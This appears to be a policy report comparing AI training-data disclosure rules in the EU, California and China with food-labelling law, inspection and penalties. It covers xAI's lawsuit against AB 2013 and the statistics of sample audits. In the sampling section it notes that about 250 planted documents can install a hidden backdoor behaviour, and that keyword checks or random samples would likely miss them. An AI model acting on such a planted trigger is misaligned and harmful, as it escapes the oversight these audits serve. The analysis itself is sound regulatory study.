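Some of the text is boilerplate. OpenAI describes its unnamed private datasets only as spanning "a diverse set of domains and contexts", which, much like the word "flavourings" on a food label, doesn't identify the contents. The same sentence appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* and *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, with only the model's name changed.

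OpenAI's two filings also seem to give conflicting dates. In California, the company said it began collecting data around 2018. In the EU, it gave the period for scraped data as March 2013 to May 2026, although OpenAI was not founded until 2015. The 2013 date may refer to pages that someone else had collected, or to when the pages were first published. Neither filing explains the discrepancy, so readers can't tell which date is right.

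### What an illustrator can find out

Suppose an illustrator has posted her work on her own website since 2015 and also on a large art-sharing site. She wants to know whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on her pictures and, if so, where OpenAI got them, whether the company respected her wishes, and what she can do now.

She learns from the summary that OpenAI used more than a billion images from public sources, partners and other models. This makes it only plausible that her pictures were among them. OpenAI confirmed that it used public image datasets but didn't name them. The only dataset it named is Common Crawl, which it listed as a source of text only.

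A proper list of domains would help an artist find out whether her work was used, but perhaps not enough. If OpenAI had scraped 30 million sites, the European Commission's form would require it to name the three million from which it took the most. That list would surely include a large art-sharing site, but it might leave out the artist's own site with a few dozen pictures. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell site owners on request whether they scraped a particular site.

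The summary is most useful for protecting her future work. OpenAI wrote that GPTBot obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner can tell crawlers to stay away, so she can block GPTBot by name. But OpenAI announced GPTBot only in 2023, and a block on her own site does not affect copies elsewhere. The summary does not make clear whether OpenAI discards pictures it collected before a site blocked GPTBot.

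Artists could search LAION-5B, a public index of web images, without relying on a written summary because the index itself was open. In 2022 a company called Spawning built a tool that let them type in their names and see which of their pictures were in the index.

### Three gaps

Shen and colleagues call the illustrator's problem a specification gap: the disclosure a law requires does not serve the law's stated aim. They matched each aim with the least information that would achieve it. The last column of this selection compares their list with the two laws.

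| Aim | Minimum disclosure | Required in the EU or California? |
|---|---|---|
| See whether the data came from varied sources | A description of sources and collection | Yes, in outline |
| Avoid products trained on personal data | Whether the data includes any | Yes, in California |
| Learn whether a model was trained on one's own details or work | A way to look them up | No |
| Check that the data represents a population | A large random sample, or all the data | No |
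| Check whether test questions were in the data | A way to look them up | No |
| Choose products made with fairly paid labour | Who labelled the data and what they earned | No |

Even with more data, an auditor could not always tell whether a model is fair. The balance of a dataset does not by itself determine the model's fairness, because a developer can give extra weight to under-represented groups during training.

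The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone can make developers do. Shen and colleagues recommend a named agency with enough funding to work, and proportionate penalties. California's law provides none of these. The EU has the agency and the penalties. The EU's form also makes omissions easy to spot, so a small university group was able to show that developers had left out the domains.

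The impact gap is the possibility that even accurate, well-enforced disclosure may not change what developers do. American home loans come with some 50 disclosure forms, which confuse borrowers and have not stopped predatory lending. Shen and colleagues therefore want summaries written for journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can explain them to everyone else. The Dublin grades, an early example, show how developers differ, but there is no evidence yet that developers lose customers because of bad grades.

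### Why developers write so little

Developers give three main reasons for keeping their summaries short, and the protection of trade secrets has influenced the rules most. xAI has sued to block California's law, partly on this ground. A developer can gain a commercial advantage from its choice and proportions of data, and the Commission accepted this when it left proportions off the form. The names of scraped websites are harder to defend as secrets. The Commission considered the question and still asked for them, and any site's owner can see visits from OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, in the site's logs. But a rival with a complete list could learn something about a developer's priorities that no single site owner could work out.

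Fear of lawsuits probably explains more of the pattern in the filings. Developers are fairly open about crawlers and opt-outs, which make them look careful, and vague about books, websites and private suppliers, where details could identify a potential plaintiff. That fear also explains why a developer might describe public-domain material in detail and copyrighted material in a single sentence. For the public, the possibility of lawsuits is a reason for disclosure, since the EU's law is meant to help people enforce their rights.

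The size of the datasets does not explain the missing domains, though it is a good reason for not listing every document or finding the owner of every picture. A crawler has to record the address of each page it visits, and a computer can add up the totals by site. The Commission even suggested providing the list as a downloadable file.

### Contents and reasons

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that even a full list of contents would not be enough for people who want to challenge a dataset, because they need to know why the developer chose some material and rejected the rest. Crawlers, for example, follow rules about which pages to visit first, and research suggests that these rules can favour older, much-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. A list of domains would not reveal those rules. Orr also objects that developers write their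 documentation afterwards, as a tidy account that hides their improvised decisions.

This argument is persuasive about bias. A Welsh speaker may care less about how many Welsh pages a dataset contains than about whether a quality filter removed most of them, because a developer can correct a filter. The argument is less persuasive about copyright and privacy. An illustrator needs to know whether OpenAI used her pictures, and even a thoughtful explanation of why it wanted pictures like hers would not help her much.

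Reasons for using data are also easier to make up than descriptions of what the data contains. California already asks developers for a reason, in the second of its twelve disclosure items. OpenAI answered that data helps its systems "better understand human language and the world", which is too general to disprove or to learn anything from.

Food regulators avoid such answers by requiring records made during production, such as a cannery's log of cooking times. A developer's equivalent would be dated versions of its filters, with the test results that led it to adopt them. These would answer Orr's question much better than an essay written for publication. But they would also reveal the methods that developers have the best claim to keep secret, so an inspector would probably have to read them in confidence.

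## Court rulings: when the state may demand a list of ingredients

American companies can raise two constitutional objections to a law that makes them publish what is in a product. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without paying for it. A trade secret can count as property, and publication destroys it. The First Amendment protects silence as well as speech, so the government needs a reason to make a company say something, even if it is true. Food companies raised both objections long before xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, raised them against AB 2013, California's training-data law.

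### A secret syrup

In the 1910s the Corn Products Refining Company sold a table syrup called Mary Jane, which was about 85% corn syrup, with some molasses and sorghum. Kansas required makers of mixed syrups to print the percentage of each ingredient on the label. The company objected that the syrup was wholesome, that it had its own distinctive name, and that the label would reveal the recipe.

In *Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy* (1919), the Supreme Court sided with Kansas. It held that nobody has a constitutional right to sell goods without giving the buyer "fair information of what it is that is being sold", and that a manufacturer's right to keep a recipe secret is subject to the state's power to promote fair dealing. The federal food law of 1906 mostly excused makers of wholesome proprietary foods from revealing their formulas, but the Court allowed Kansas to require more disclosure.

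The company had little basis for a free speech argument, because the Supreme Court did not apply the First Amendment's speech clause to the states until 1925 or protect ordinary advertising until 1976. *Eddy* therefore answers only the secrecy objection.

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) refined that answer. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency test data before it could sell a pesticide, and Congress later let the agency use the data to judge rivals' products and publish some of it. The Court ruled that trade secrets are property, but that a taking depends on what the company could reasonably expect when it submitted them. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so Monsanto could claim compensation for data it submitted in those years. It had no such claim for data submitted before 1972, when the law gave no guarantee, or after 1978, when Monsanto knew the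 new terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell. The Court cited *Eddy* on this last point.

Courts do not always uphold laws that require ingredient lists. Massachusetts wanted cigarette makers to report the additives in each brand, and planned to publish the lists where that might help public health. In 2002 a federal appeals court held that this would take the companies' trade secrets.

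### Three tests for forced speech

How good a reason the government needs under the First Amendment depends on which test a court applies.

| Test | Typical use | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Political and other fully protected speech | A compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it; few laws pass |
| *Central Hudson* (1980) | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
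| *Zauderer* (1985) | Factual commercial disclosures | A reasonable connection to a legitimate aim, without an undue burden |

Zauderer was an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this because the information was "purely factual and uncontroversial" and because an advertiser has little legitimate interest in withholding it. Lawyers still dispute whether this lenient test covers all factual disclosures about products or only those that correct a misleading advertisement.

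### Milk and meat

Vermont's milk case shows how a law requiring a truthful label can fail in court. In the 1990s some farmers began injecting cows with rBST, a synthetic growth hormone that increases milk production. The FDA had approved it and found no significant difference in the milk. Vermont nevertheless required shops to identify milk from treated cows, and dairy companies sued.

Vermont defended the label by citing its residents' strong interest and their right to know, not by claiming that the milk was unsafe. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), a federal appeals court applied *Central Hudson* and ruled by two votes to one that "consumer curiosity" alone could not justify compelling even an accurate statement. The majority reasoned that states could otherwise demand endless details about how companies make their products. The dissenting judge, Pierre Leval,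 thought Vermonters had real concerns about health, the cows and small dairy farms. He also argued that the First Amendment protects commercial speech so that consumers get information, which the label would have given them. Five years later the same court upheld mandatory labels on lamps containing mercury and limited *Amestoy* to laws justified only by consumer curiosity.

The meat industry lost a similar fight. A 2013 federal rule required labels on cuts of meat to state where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. In *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), the full appeals court in Washington, DC applied *Zauderer*, although the labels did not correct any deception. It accepted three reasons for the rule: the long history of origin labels, shoppers' wish to choose American meat and the usefulness of the information in a disease outbreak. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court,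 agreed with the result but wrote that giving consumers information cannot be a sufficient interest by itself, because every disclosure law does that. (The beef and pork labels did not last. Congress repealed them in 2015 after the World Trade Organization authorised Canada and Mexico to retaliate.)

Both cases concerned how farmers had produced the food, which shoppers could not tell from the food itself. The cases differed mainly in the reasons the government gave. A legislature that wants training-data disclosures to survive in court should therefore put reasons on record beyond the public's right to know.

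### Spices and flavors

Congress settled most of the conflict over recipes in 1938. A packaged food must list its ingredients, but the manufacturer can write "spices" or "flavorings" without naming each one. The list usually gives no percentages, so it reveals less than the Kansas syrup label did. A cola maker has to declare the sweetener, caffeine and phosphoric acid, but can list the ingredients rivals would most like to know about as "natural flavors".

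The exemption does not apply where secrecy could injure someone. Since 2006, labels have had to identify milk, peanuts and other major allergens even when they are part of a flavouring.

AB 2013 has no such exemption, as LawAI, a legal research group, points out. A similar exemption for training data could let a developer group most sources under general headings but require it to name the types most likely to cause harm, such as medical records or known pirate libraries. The difficulty is that flavourings make up a tiny part of most foods, whereas a developer may regard its entire selection of sources as secret.

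### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would give rivals a roadmap, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. It also argued that the law compelled speech and was too vague to follow. The next day xAI posted a short summary that, by its own account, revealed no secrets. It told the court that full compliance would require more.

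On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. But he sided with xAI on the preliminary question of whether it had enough at stake to sue, because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against the company (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026).

The takings claim failed because xAI gave too little detail about its own datasets. It wrote about AI companies in general and conceded that many use overlapping datasets. It did not allege that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but could not tell whether xAI had one that the law would expose.

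The speech claim came closer to succeeding. Under recent precedent in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, a law that makes a company address the public directly faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. Bernal found that the summaries probably were commercial speech, because they help people choose between models. Before relying on a model's answers, for example, someone might want to know whether its developer had trained it on certain medical data. Bernal also rejected xAI's suggestion that California was trying to influence models' output. The remark about biased data that xAI quoted came from a labour federation, not from the statute or a legislator.

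Bernal then chose *Central Hudson* over the more lenient *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has mostly used *Zauderer* for misleading advertisements. The judge thought it "strains credulity" to suppose that no consumer could use the summaries. But the ruling was provisional. In extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal wrote that later evidence might show that the summaries were of little use or that the law went too far. xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, but an injunction requires a likelihood of winning.

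The vagueness claim also failed. "High-level summary" might be unclear by itself, but a list of topics follows it, and xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent trouble.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* Bernal has paused the case in the lower court, and the law remains in force. At the hearing Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, which was also the majority's worry in *Amestoy*.

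### How the lawyers use the food cases

The extracts from Bernal's order do not mention any of the three food cases, but the judge noted that "consumer curiosity" is generally not enough, which is the rule from *Amestoy*.

Both sides have cited the meat case. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a related Supreme Court case, quotes Kavanaugh's warning, itself a quotation from *Amestoy*, that there would be "no end to the information that states could require manufacturers to disclose". xAI argued that, by the same logic, a state could make Whole Foods prove that its groceries are sustainable or make Goldman Sachs report its junior bankers' hours. It compared its training data to Coca-Cola's secret formula.

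Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit, joined 28 scholars and civil society groups in filing a brief in support of California. They called the summary "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label" and cited the meat case to show that *Zauderer* applies to more than misleading advertisements. They also noted that xAI's lawyers had compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets at the February hearing. Neither brief cites *Eddy*, although it is the Supreme Court case closest to a dispute over a secret recipe.

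Courts could look to a precedent about social media instead of food labels. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that made platforms report how they handled hate speech and disinformation, because the reports would reveal their opinions on divisive subjects. xAI says AB 2013 does something similar by requiring developers to explain how datasets serve a system's purpose and why they cleaned the data. The law does require explanations, but one such as "we removed duplicates" is not a political opinion.

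The court could also uphold the law's questions about sources and dates but block the ones about reasons. It made a similar split on 9 November 2026, when it let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy but paused the requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

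### Does the syrup rule fit a dataset?

A competent chemist could have learned a good deal about the recipe from a jar of Mary Jane syrup, so the company gave up little secrecy by labeling it. A developer's rivals cannot recover its training data from the finished model, and the choice of data may explain much of the model's quality, as it did for Microsoft's Phi-4. Disclosure could therefore harm a developer more than it harmed the syrup maker.

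Whether a state may demand a list of ingredients depends partly on how much detail it requires. Kansas required exact percentages, while California accepts general ranges and does not ask for a recipe. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing. If the attorney general accepts those summaries, xAI will struggle to show that compliance destroys anything valuable. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could tell competitors what to collect.

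xAI has a better argument about timing. AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before California enacted it. The Supreme Court let Monsanto seek compensation only for data it had submitted under a promise of confidentiality that the government later withdrew. Sokhansanj thinks the law's retroactive reach could similarly strengthen xAI's claim. That argument would not help with models xAI built after September 2024, because it knew the rules by then.

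The benefit to users is also less certain than it was for syrup buyers. Anyone who wanted molasses could see from the label that Mary Jane contained very little. AI researchers told the Ninth Circuit that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its data (MLex reported on their brief in July). But Shen and colleagues found that the required summaries are too coarse for several of the law's aims, and Orr called the published ones "vague and ineffective". Although these critics want stronger disclosure, their findings are the kind of evidence that Bernal invited from xAI.

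California's two defences are therefore in tension. A vaguer summary weakens the takings claim because it reveals less to rivals, but a summary too vague to help a competitor may also be too vague to help a customer, in which case it does not directly advance the state's interest. xAI's position is more consistent than it looks, because a rival's engineers could learn something from a list of sources that means nothing to an ordinary user.

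*Zauderer* would make California's case easier because it requires the state to prove less. In its brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, supports a relaxed standard for accurate product information. Without such a standard, ordinary food labels might also need more evidence than legislators ever collected.

### Telling the regulator in confidence

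A company can also give the details to a regulator that keeps them secret. Canners of low-acid food, for example, already file their heating times and temperatures with the FDA, and an official who leaks a trade secret obtained under the food law commits a crime. California's SB 53, a separate law on the most powerful AI models, lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. Sokhansanj describes such provisions as a "safety valve" against takings claims.

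Oregon has tested the approach on drug prices. If a drug costs at least $100 a month and its price rises by 10% or more in a year, the manufacturer must report its costs, its profits and the reasons for the increase to the state. Officials publish the reports but withhold trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. The drug industry sued in 2019, and the Ninth Circuit rejected its two constitutional objections in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). The court held that the reports were commercial speech and that the law passed even the *Central Hudson* test. One judge dissented over the requirement to explain prices.

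By May 2020, manufacturers had used the secrecy clause to claim 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports, more than four per report. According to the industry, the total had passed 10,500 by the end of 2023. Oregon has never published any of them. AI developers would have at least as much reason to mark everything confidential, so a similar law would need officials with the time and expertise to reject bad claims.

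Even this milder disclosure is not legally secure. The industry has petitioned the Supreme Court to hear the Oregon case, and on 22 June 2026 the justices asked for the federal government's view. They do this for only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions they receive each term, according to Morgan (2026), in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*. If they take the case, their ruling could matter more for AB 2013 than the Ninth Circuit's.

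Confidential filing would let a regulator check a developer's public summary against the full record, which the public cannot do. But journalists could not compare developers, and an illustrator would learn nothing about her own pictures unless the regulator also answered individual questions. The regulator could say whether a particular work was in the dataset without revealing the rest. California would first have to choose an agency to receive the files.

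## Field records of inspection, penalties and recall

A regulator that receives a developer's files in confidence still has to check them. Food inspectors have done similar work since the 1870s, and in a few places somebody measured whether food became purer as a result.

### Britain's public analysts

The returns that analysts filed under the 1875 Act form one of the first long series of figures on food fraud. The City of London's Medical Officer of Health collected the averages for England and Wales in a report for 1909. Analysts found 16.2% of samples adulterated in 1877–81. The rate fell in each five-year period after that, to 11.7% in 1887–91 and 8.5% in 1902–06.

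Officers were also taking many more samples. The Medical Officer of Health for the City of London counted 17,823 in 1881 and 97,985 in 1909. In the City itself, the number of samples rose from 169 in 1891 to 1,190 in 1909, and the adulteration rate fell from 13.1% in 1901 to 2.8% in 1910.

These figures describe what officers bought, and ordinary customers often got something worse. *Sophistication Detected* reports that shopkeepers cheated their regular customers more than strangers. *Food Adulteration* (1910) reports that in Scotland in 1909, about 10% of samples taken with the legal formalities were adulterated, compared with 17% of those that officers bought informally. Sellers may have recognised the officers, or the officers may have bought informally from traders they already suspected. The Medical Officer of Health for Westminster cited a government report from the 1890s in which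 17.7% of London's milk samples were adulterated, but 47.5% of those taken on a Sunday were, perhaps because dealers did not expect an inspector that day.

The decline was probably real despite these biases. Most of them existed throughout the period, and by the end of the 1880s bread, beer and tea were almost free of adulteration.

Milk remained a problem because watering it still paid. *Food Adulteration in 1902* (1903), an article in the journal *The Hospital*, reports that analysts condemned 6,281 of 72,321 samples and courts imposed 2,928 penalties totalling £7,064, or about £2 8s each. A dairyman who sold ten gallons a day, one of them water, at fourpence a quart would have earned about £24 a year from the water. Even if courts fined him the average amount every year, he would have kept more than £20, and few dealers were fined that often. A magistrate in Walsall dismissed a case over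 milk with 7% added water as "paltry". The Home Secretary asked magistrates to consider whether their fines would deter anyone.

After the government set minimum levels of fat and other solids in 1901, some dealers also began to thin rich milk until it only just met them. *The Hospital* called for milk sellers to hold a licence that they would lose on conviction, which would have raised *F* far above £2.

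Central government had more success with local authorities that did little testing. An 1899 Act, in the Irish Statute Book, required them to take samples and allowed central boards to step in if they failed to. The number of districts that analysed fewer than one sample per 1,000 people fell from 93 in 1898 to 25 by 1902.

The results also depended on where officers took their samples. In Islington in 1902, 2% of milk samples from railway stations were adulterated, compared with 12% of samples taken elsewhere, so most of the water went in after the milk reached London. An inspector who checked training data only on arrival could likewise miss whatever the developer added later.

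### Salmonella in American meat

In July 1996 the US Department of Agriculture ordered meat and poultry plants to adopt a process control system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Three years earlier, undercooked hamburgers contaminated with *E. coli* had killed four children. Under HACCP, each plant had to identify its own hazards and keep records. Government inspectors tested the meat for salmonella, and the department set each salmonella limit at the national average it had measured before the rule. Large plants had to comply from January 1998 and the smallest from January 2000.

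Before the rule, 20% of chicken carcasses and 7.5% of ground beef samples had salmonella. The rate for chicken fell to about 9% by 2000 but rose again to about 16% by 2005. The rate for ground beef kept falling, to about 1%. These comparisons are rough, because the earlier surveys represented national production and the later samples came from plants the department chose to test.

Enforcement had meanwhile become harder. Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground meat bought from slaughterhouses, failed the salmonella test three times, once with 47% of its samples positive. When the department tried to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant, the company sued. A federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that failing the test did not prove the plant was unsanitary, since the meat could have been contaminated before it arrived. The ruling does not readily explain the rise in salmonella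 in chicken, because the case was about beef, where contamination kept falling. In 2006 the department announced it would test the worst chicken plants more often, and in 2008 it began to publish their names. By then the rate for chicken had fallen to about 7%.

The meat became cleaner, but people's health did not improve as much. The Centers for Disease Control found that infections with the dangerous strain of *E. coli* were 44% lower in 2010 than in 1996–98, but salmonella infections had not fallen. People also catch salmonella from eggs, vegetables and pets, so cleaner meat could have prevented some cases without lowering the total.

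### Lead in Bangladeshi turmeric

The most dramatic fall in the record comes from Bangladesh, where processors used lead chromate, a yellow paint pigment, to brighten turmeric roots. Undark's *The Vice of Spice* describes how researchers and officials stopped them:

1. Doctors could not explain high levels of lead in the blood of pregnant women and children in rural areas with no battery recyclers or painted houses nearby. Jenna Forsyth, a doctoral student at Stanford, and Bangladeshi colleagues tested rice, soil, jewellery and food containers before they tried turmeric. Lead comes in several isotopes, and the mixture in the women's blood matched turmeric best.
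2. From 2017 the team followed the trade through the main growing districts. They found sacks of pigment at some of the mills that polish the dried roots. Traders dated the practice to a flood in 1988 that had darkened the crop.
3. In 2019 the researchers took their findings to the press, to traders and to the Bangladesh Food Safety Authority. The authority distributed about 50,000 flyers, which explained the danger and threatened sellers with prosecution.
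4. Officials raided Shyambazar, the country's largest wholesale spice market, with an X-ray analyser that detects lead on the spot. They seized nearly 2,000 pounds of turmeric and fined two wholesalers a total of 800,000 taka, or more than $9,000.
5. The researchers came back a few months later, when about 5% of 157 samples contained the pigment, and again in 2021.

Forsyth and colleagues published the results in *Food safety policy enforcement and associated actions reduce lead chromate adulteration* (2023). The share of market samples with detectable lead fell from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021. The researchers found direct evidence of the pigment at 30% of the mills they visited in 2017 and at none in 2021. Blood lead fell by a median of 30% among 15 mill workers.

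The study had no comparison region, so it cannot separate the effects of the raid and the publicity. But the practice had lasted three decades and then nearly vanished within months, so a coincidence is unlikely. *Systemic drivers of toxic food adulteration* found lead chromate in all 15 cities tested across the border in the Indian state of Bihar, and more than half of the samples exceeded the legal limit for lead.

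One raid would not normally deter a whole industry, but it may have been enough here because many processors were adding the pigment only to keep up with each other. Mohammad Abdullah Sheikh, a trader who never used coloured turmeric at home, told Undark that wholesalers had sometimes refused roots without the pigment. Once everyone stopped adding it, the duller turmeric sold well and processors were no worse off. Training data is only partly comparable. A developer may download pirated books because its rivals do, but the books would still improve its model if the rivals stopped.

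The success was also narrower than the headline figure suggests. Turmeric was one of several sources of lead, and the Center for Global Development's *Cautious Signs of Progress on Lead Exposure in Bangladesh* reports that 38% of the country's children still had elevated blood lead in a 2025 survey. Syeda Sarwar Jahan, who led the food safety authority during the campaign, had seen punished offenders reoffend and warned that a single conviction was not enough.

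### Managers who should have known

Fines on a company may not trouble the people who run it. The British law of 1875 moved towards strict liability, under which a prosecutor does not have to prove that the seller knew about an offence, but sellers could still escape liability through the warranty defence. One health officer, whose report appears in Wellcome Library's *London's Pulse*, complained that a milk retailer had "merely to prove his belief" that the milk was pure.

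American courts extended strict liability to individual managers. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought and repackaged drugs. A jury convicted him of shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs, although it could not agree on a verdict against the company. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction five to four, without requiring proof that he knew about the shipments. The majority preferred to put the risk on someone who could have found out about the problem, because the public had no way to protect itself.

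*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the rule to a much larger firm. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. The FDA found rodents in Acme's Philadelphia warehouse, then in its Baltimore one, and wrote to Park. He said he had delegated the matter to people he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. A manager can avoid conviction by showing that he was powerless to do either. Park was fined $250, but later defendants have gone to prison. In 2015 a judge sentenced two egg company executives to three months each over a salmonella outbreak that had sickened thousands of people, and an appeals court upheld the sentences.

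The AI Act fines companies but not their managers. A rule like the one in *Park* would suit some data offences better than others. An executive can make sure that nobody downloads books from a pirate library, just as Park could have had the rats cleared out, but cannot guarantee that a crawl of billions of pages contains nothing that a stranger has planted.

### Too few inspectors

Officer liability helps an agency that, like the FDA, cannot visit every plant. The 2011 law requires inspections of high-risk American food facilities at least every three years and of other facilities at least every five. In January 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FDA had missed its inspection targets every year since 2018. The FDA had 432 food investigators. It was supposed to carry out 19,200 foreign inspections a year but averaged 917,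 or about 5% of the target.

Meat plants get far more attention, because the 1906 law put inspectors inside them. A slaughterhouse cannot legally operate without an inspector, so the government pays for thousands of them. No legislature has proposed similar inspection for training data. An inspector of AI developers would more realistically resemble an FDA inspector, who has a long list of companies and time to look briefly at only a few.

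### What a sample of 4,000 can find

China has written down how brief that look may be. GB/T 45654-2025, one of the two standards on training data that took effect in November 2025, includes a procedure for testing data. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets these thresholds:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Condition for passing |
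|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | Not fixed | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Each type of data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Each type of data, by software | 10% of the total | At least 98% acceptable |
| Collection records for data the developer gathered itself | 1,000 items | All have records |
| Data that its owner has barred others from collecting | 100 of those items | None |
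| Personal information | 4,000 items | Consent, or another legal basis, in every case |

The minimum samples and most of the pass marks appear in an appendix to the standard, labeled "for reference". In a note to the English translation published by Georgetown University, the editor doubts how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese developers compete so fiercely.

The hand check samples 4,000 items and passes a dataset if no more than 160 of them are bad. A sample of that size is good at estimating a large share. If 5% of the dataset is bad, the sample will contain about 200 bad items, give or take 14, so the dataset will almost certainly fail. If 3% is bad, the sample will contain about 120, and the dataset will almost certainly pass. The size of the dataset has almost no effect on the check's accuracy, but a dataset of a billion documents could pass with 40 million bad ones.

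Rare material is another matter. If a share *p* of the documents is bad, the chance that a random sample of 4,000 contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^4000

| Share of bad documents | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 98% |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 4% |
| 0.000025% (250 in a billion) | 0.1% |

Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a hidden behaviour. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of these from a billion documents, an inspector would have to sample about 12 million. Reading them at one minute each would take one person about a hundred working years, and the inspector would still have to recognise the document as bad.

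The software check examines more documents, and a tenth of a billion would include about 25 of the 250. The standard recommends a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, but a list of forbidden topics will not contain an attacker's secret phrase. Even if the software flagged all 25, the dataset would pass, because a 98% pass rate allows two million failures among 100 million documents.

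The rules that allow no exceptions have the opposite problem. If one item in 1,000 contained personal information that the developer had no right to use, a dataset would fail the 4,000-item check 98% of the time. Most web crawls would probably fail unless assessors interpreted "another legal basis" generously. The opt-out check is easier to pass because the sample is small. A collection in which 1% of the pages came from sites that had refused crawlers would still pass 37% of the time.

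Inspectors can find more violations by choosing where to look, as London's did when they bought milk on Sundays. China's standard takes a step in this direction by requiring a separate test of each source, so that one bad website isn't missed among thousands of clean ones. An inspector could also concentrate on sources that anyone can edit, where planting a document is easiest. Targeted samples would reveal little about the dataset as a whole, so an agency would also need to take a random sample and report the two sets of results separately.

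### The AI Office's first requests

The EU's AI Office has broader powers than most food agencies had at the start. Besides imposing fines, the Commission can now use this office to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can also demand the technical documentation that the AI Act requires developers to keep, which covers where the training data came from and how they selected it, in more detail than the public summary.

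The office sent its first requests on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Training data was one of the subjects. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, on the Commission's questions. The Commission asked the companies how they complied with copyright rules, and it contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Other questions dealt with the theft of models, outside testing and how developers monitor a model after release.

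The office began with missing forms, which are the easiest violation to prove. A developer that had published a vague summary and answered the informal questions had less reason to worry. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, then a fine if it still doesn't answer. The AI Act also allows fines for incorrect or misleading replies.

Checking whether a reply is true will be harder. The Act mentions access to a general-purpose model and its source code but does not expressly give the Commission a copy of the training data. National authorities will have full access to the datasets used to develop high-risk systems, but only once the postponed rules for those systems apply. The AI Office is also small. In 2025 the Commission put its staff at more than 125, including people whose job is to promote AI in Europe.

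Insiders could make up for some of this. Mätzler notes that the office has opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers. An engineer who downloaded a pirated collection knows it was in the data, which no outside test of the model can reliably establish.

### Penalties compared

| Case | Penalty | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| British food adulteration, 1902 | About £2 8s on average | Trader |
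| *United States v. Park*, 1975 | $250 | Company president |
| Bangladeshi turmeric, 2019 | About $4,700 each | Two wholesalers |
| California's AB 2013 | Probably up to $2,500 per violation | Developer |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Developer |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | Developer |

The total penalty in California depends on what counts as a violation. One missing summary for each of ten models would come to $25,000, a trivial sum for a large developer. But courts can also count each misleading communication. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation, for marketing that hid the risks of its pelvic implants. Nobody knows yet how many violations a court would find in an inadequate summary on a web page that millions of people could have read.

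The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. But if the AI Office detects one false answer in a hundred, the expected fine for a false answer is €6 million, while a truthful answer might invite a lawsuit like the one that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. The AI Office could deter false answers more easily by raising the detection rate, with whistleblowers and occasional full audits, than by asking for bigger fines.

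Restricting market access is closer to the licence that *The Hospital* wanted for milk sellers. It would immediately hurt a developer and the European businesses that had built products on the model, so the Commission may hesitate to use it unless the danger is serious.

### Tracing an ingredient

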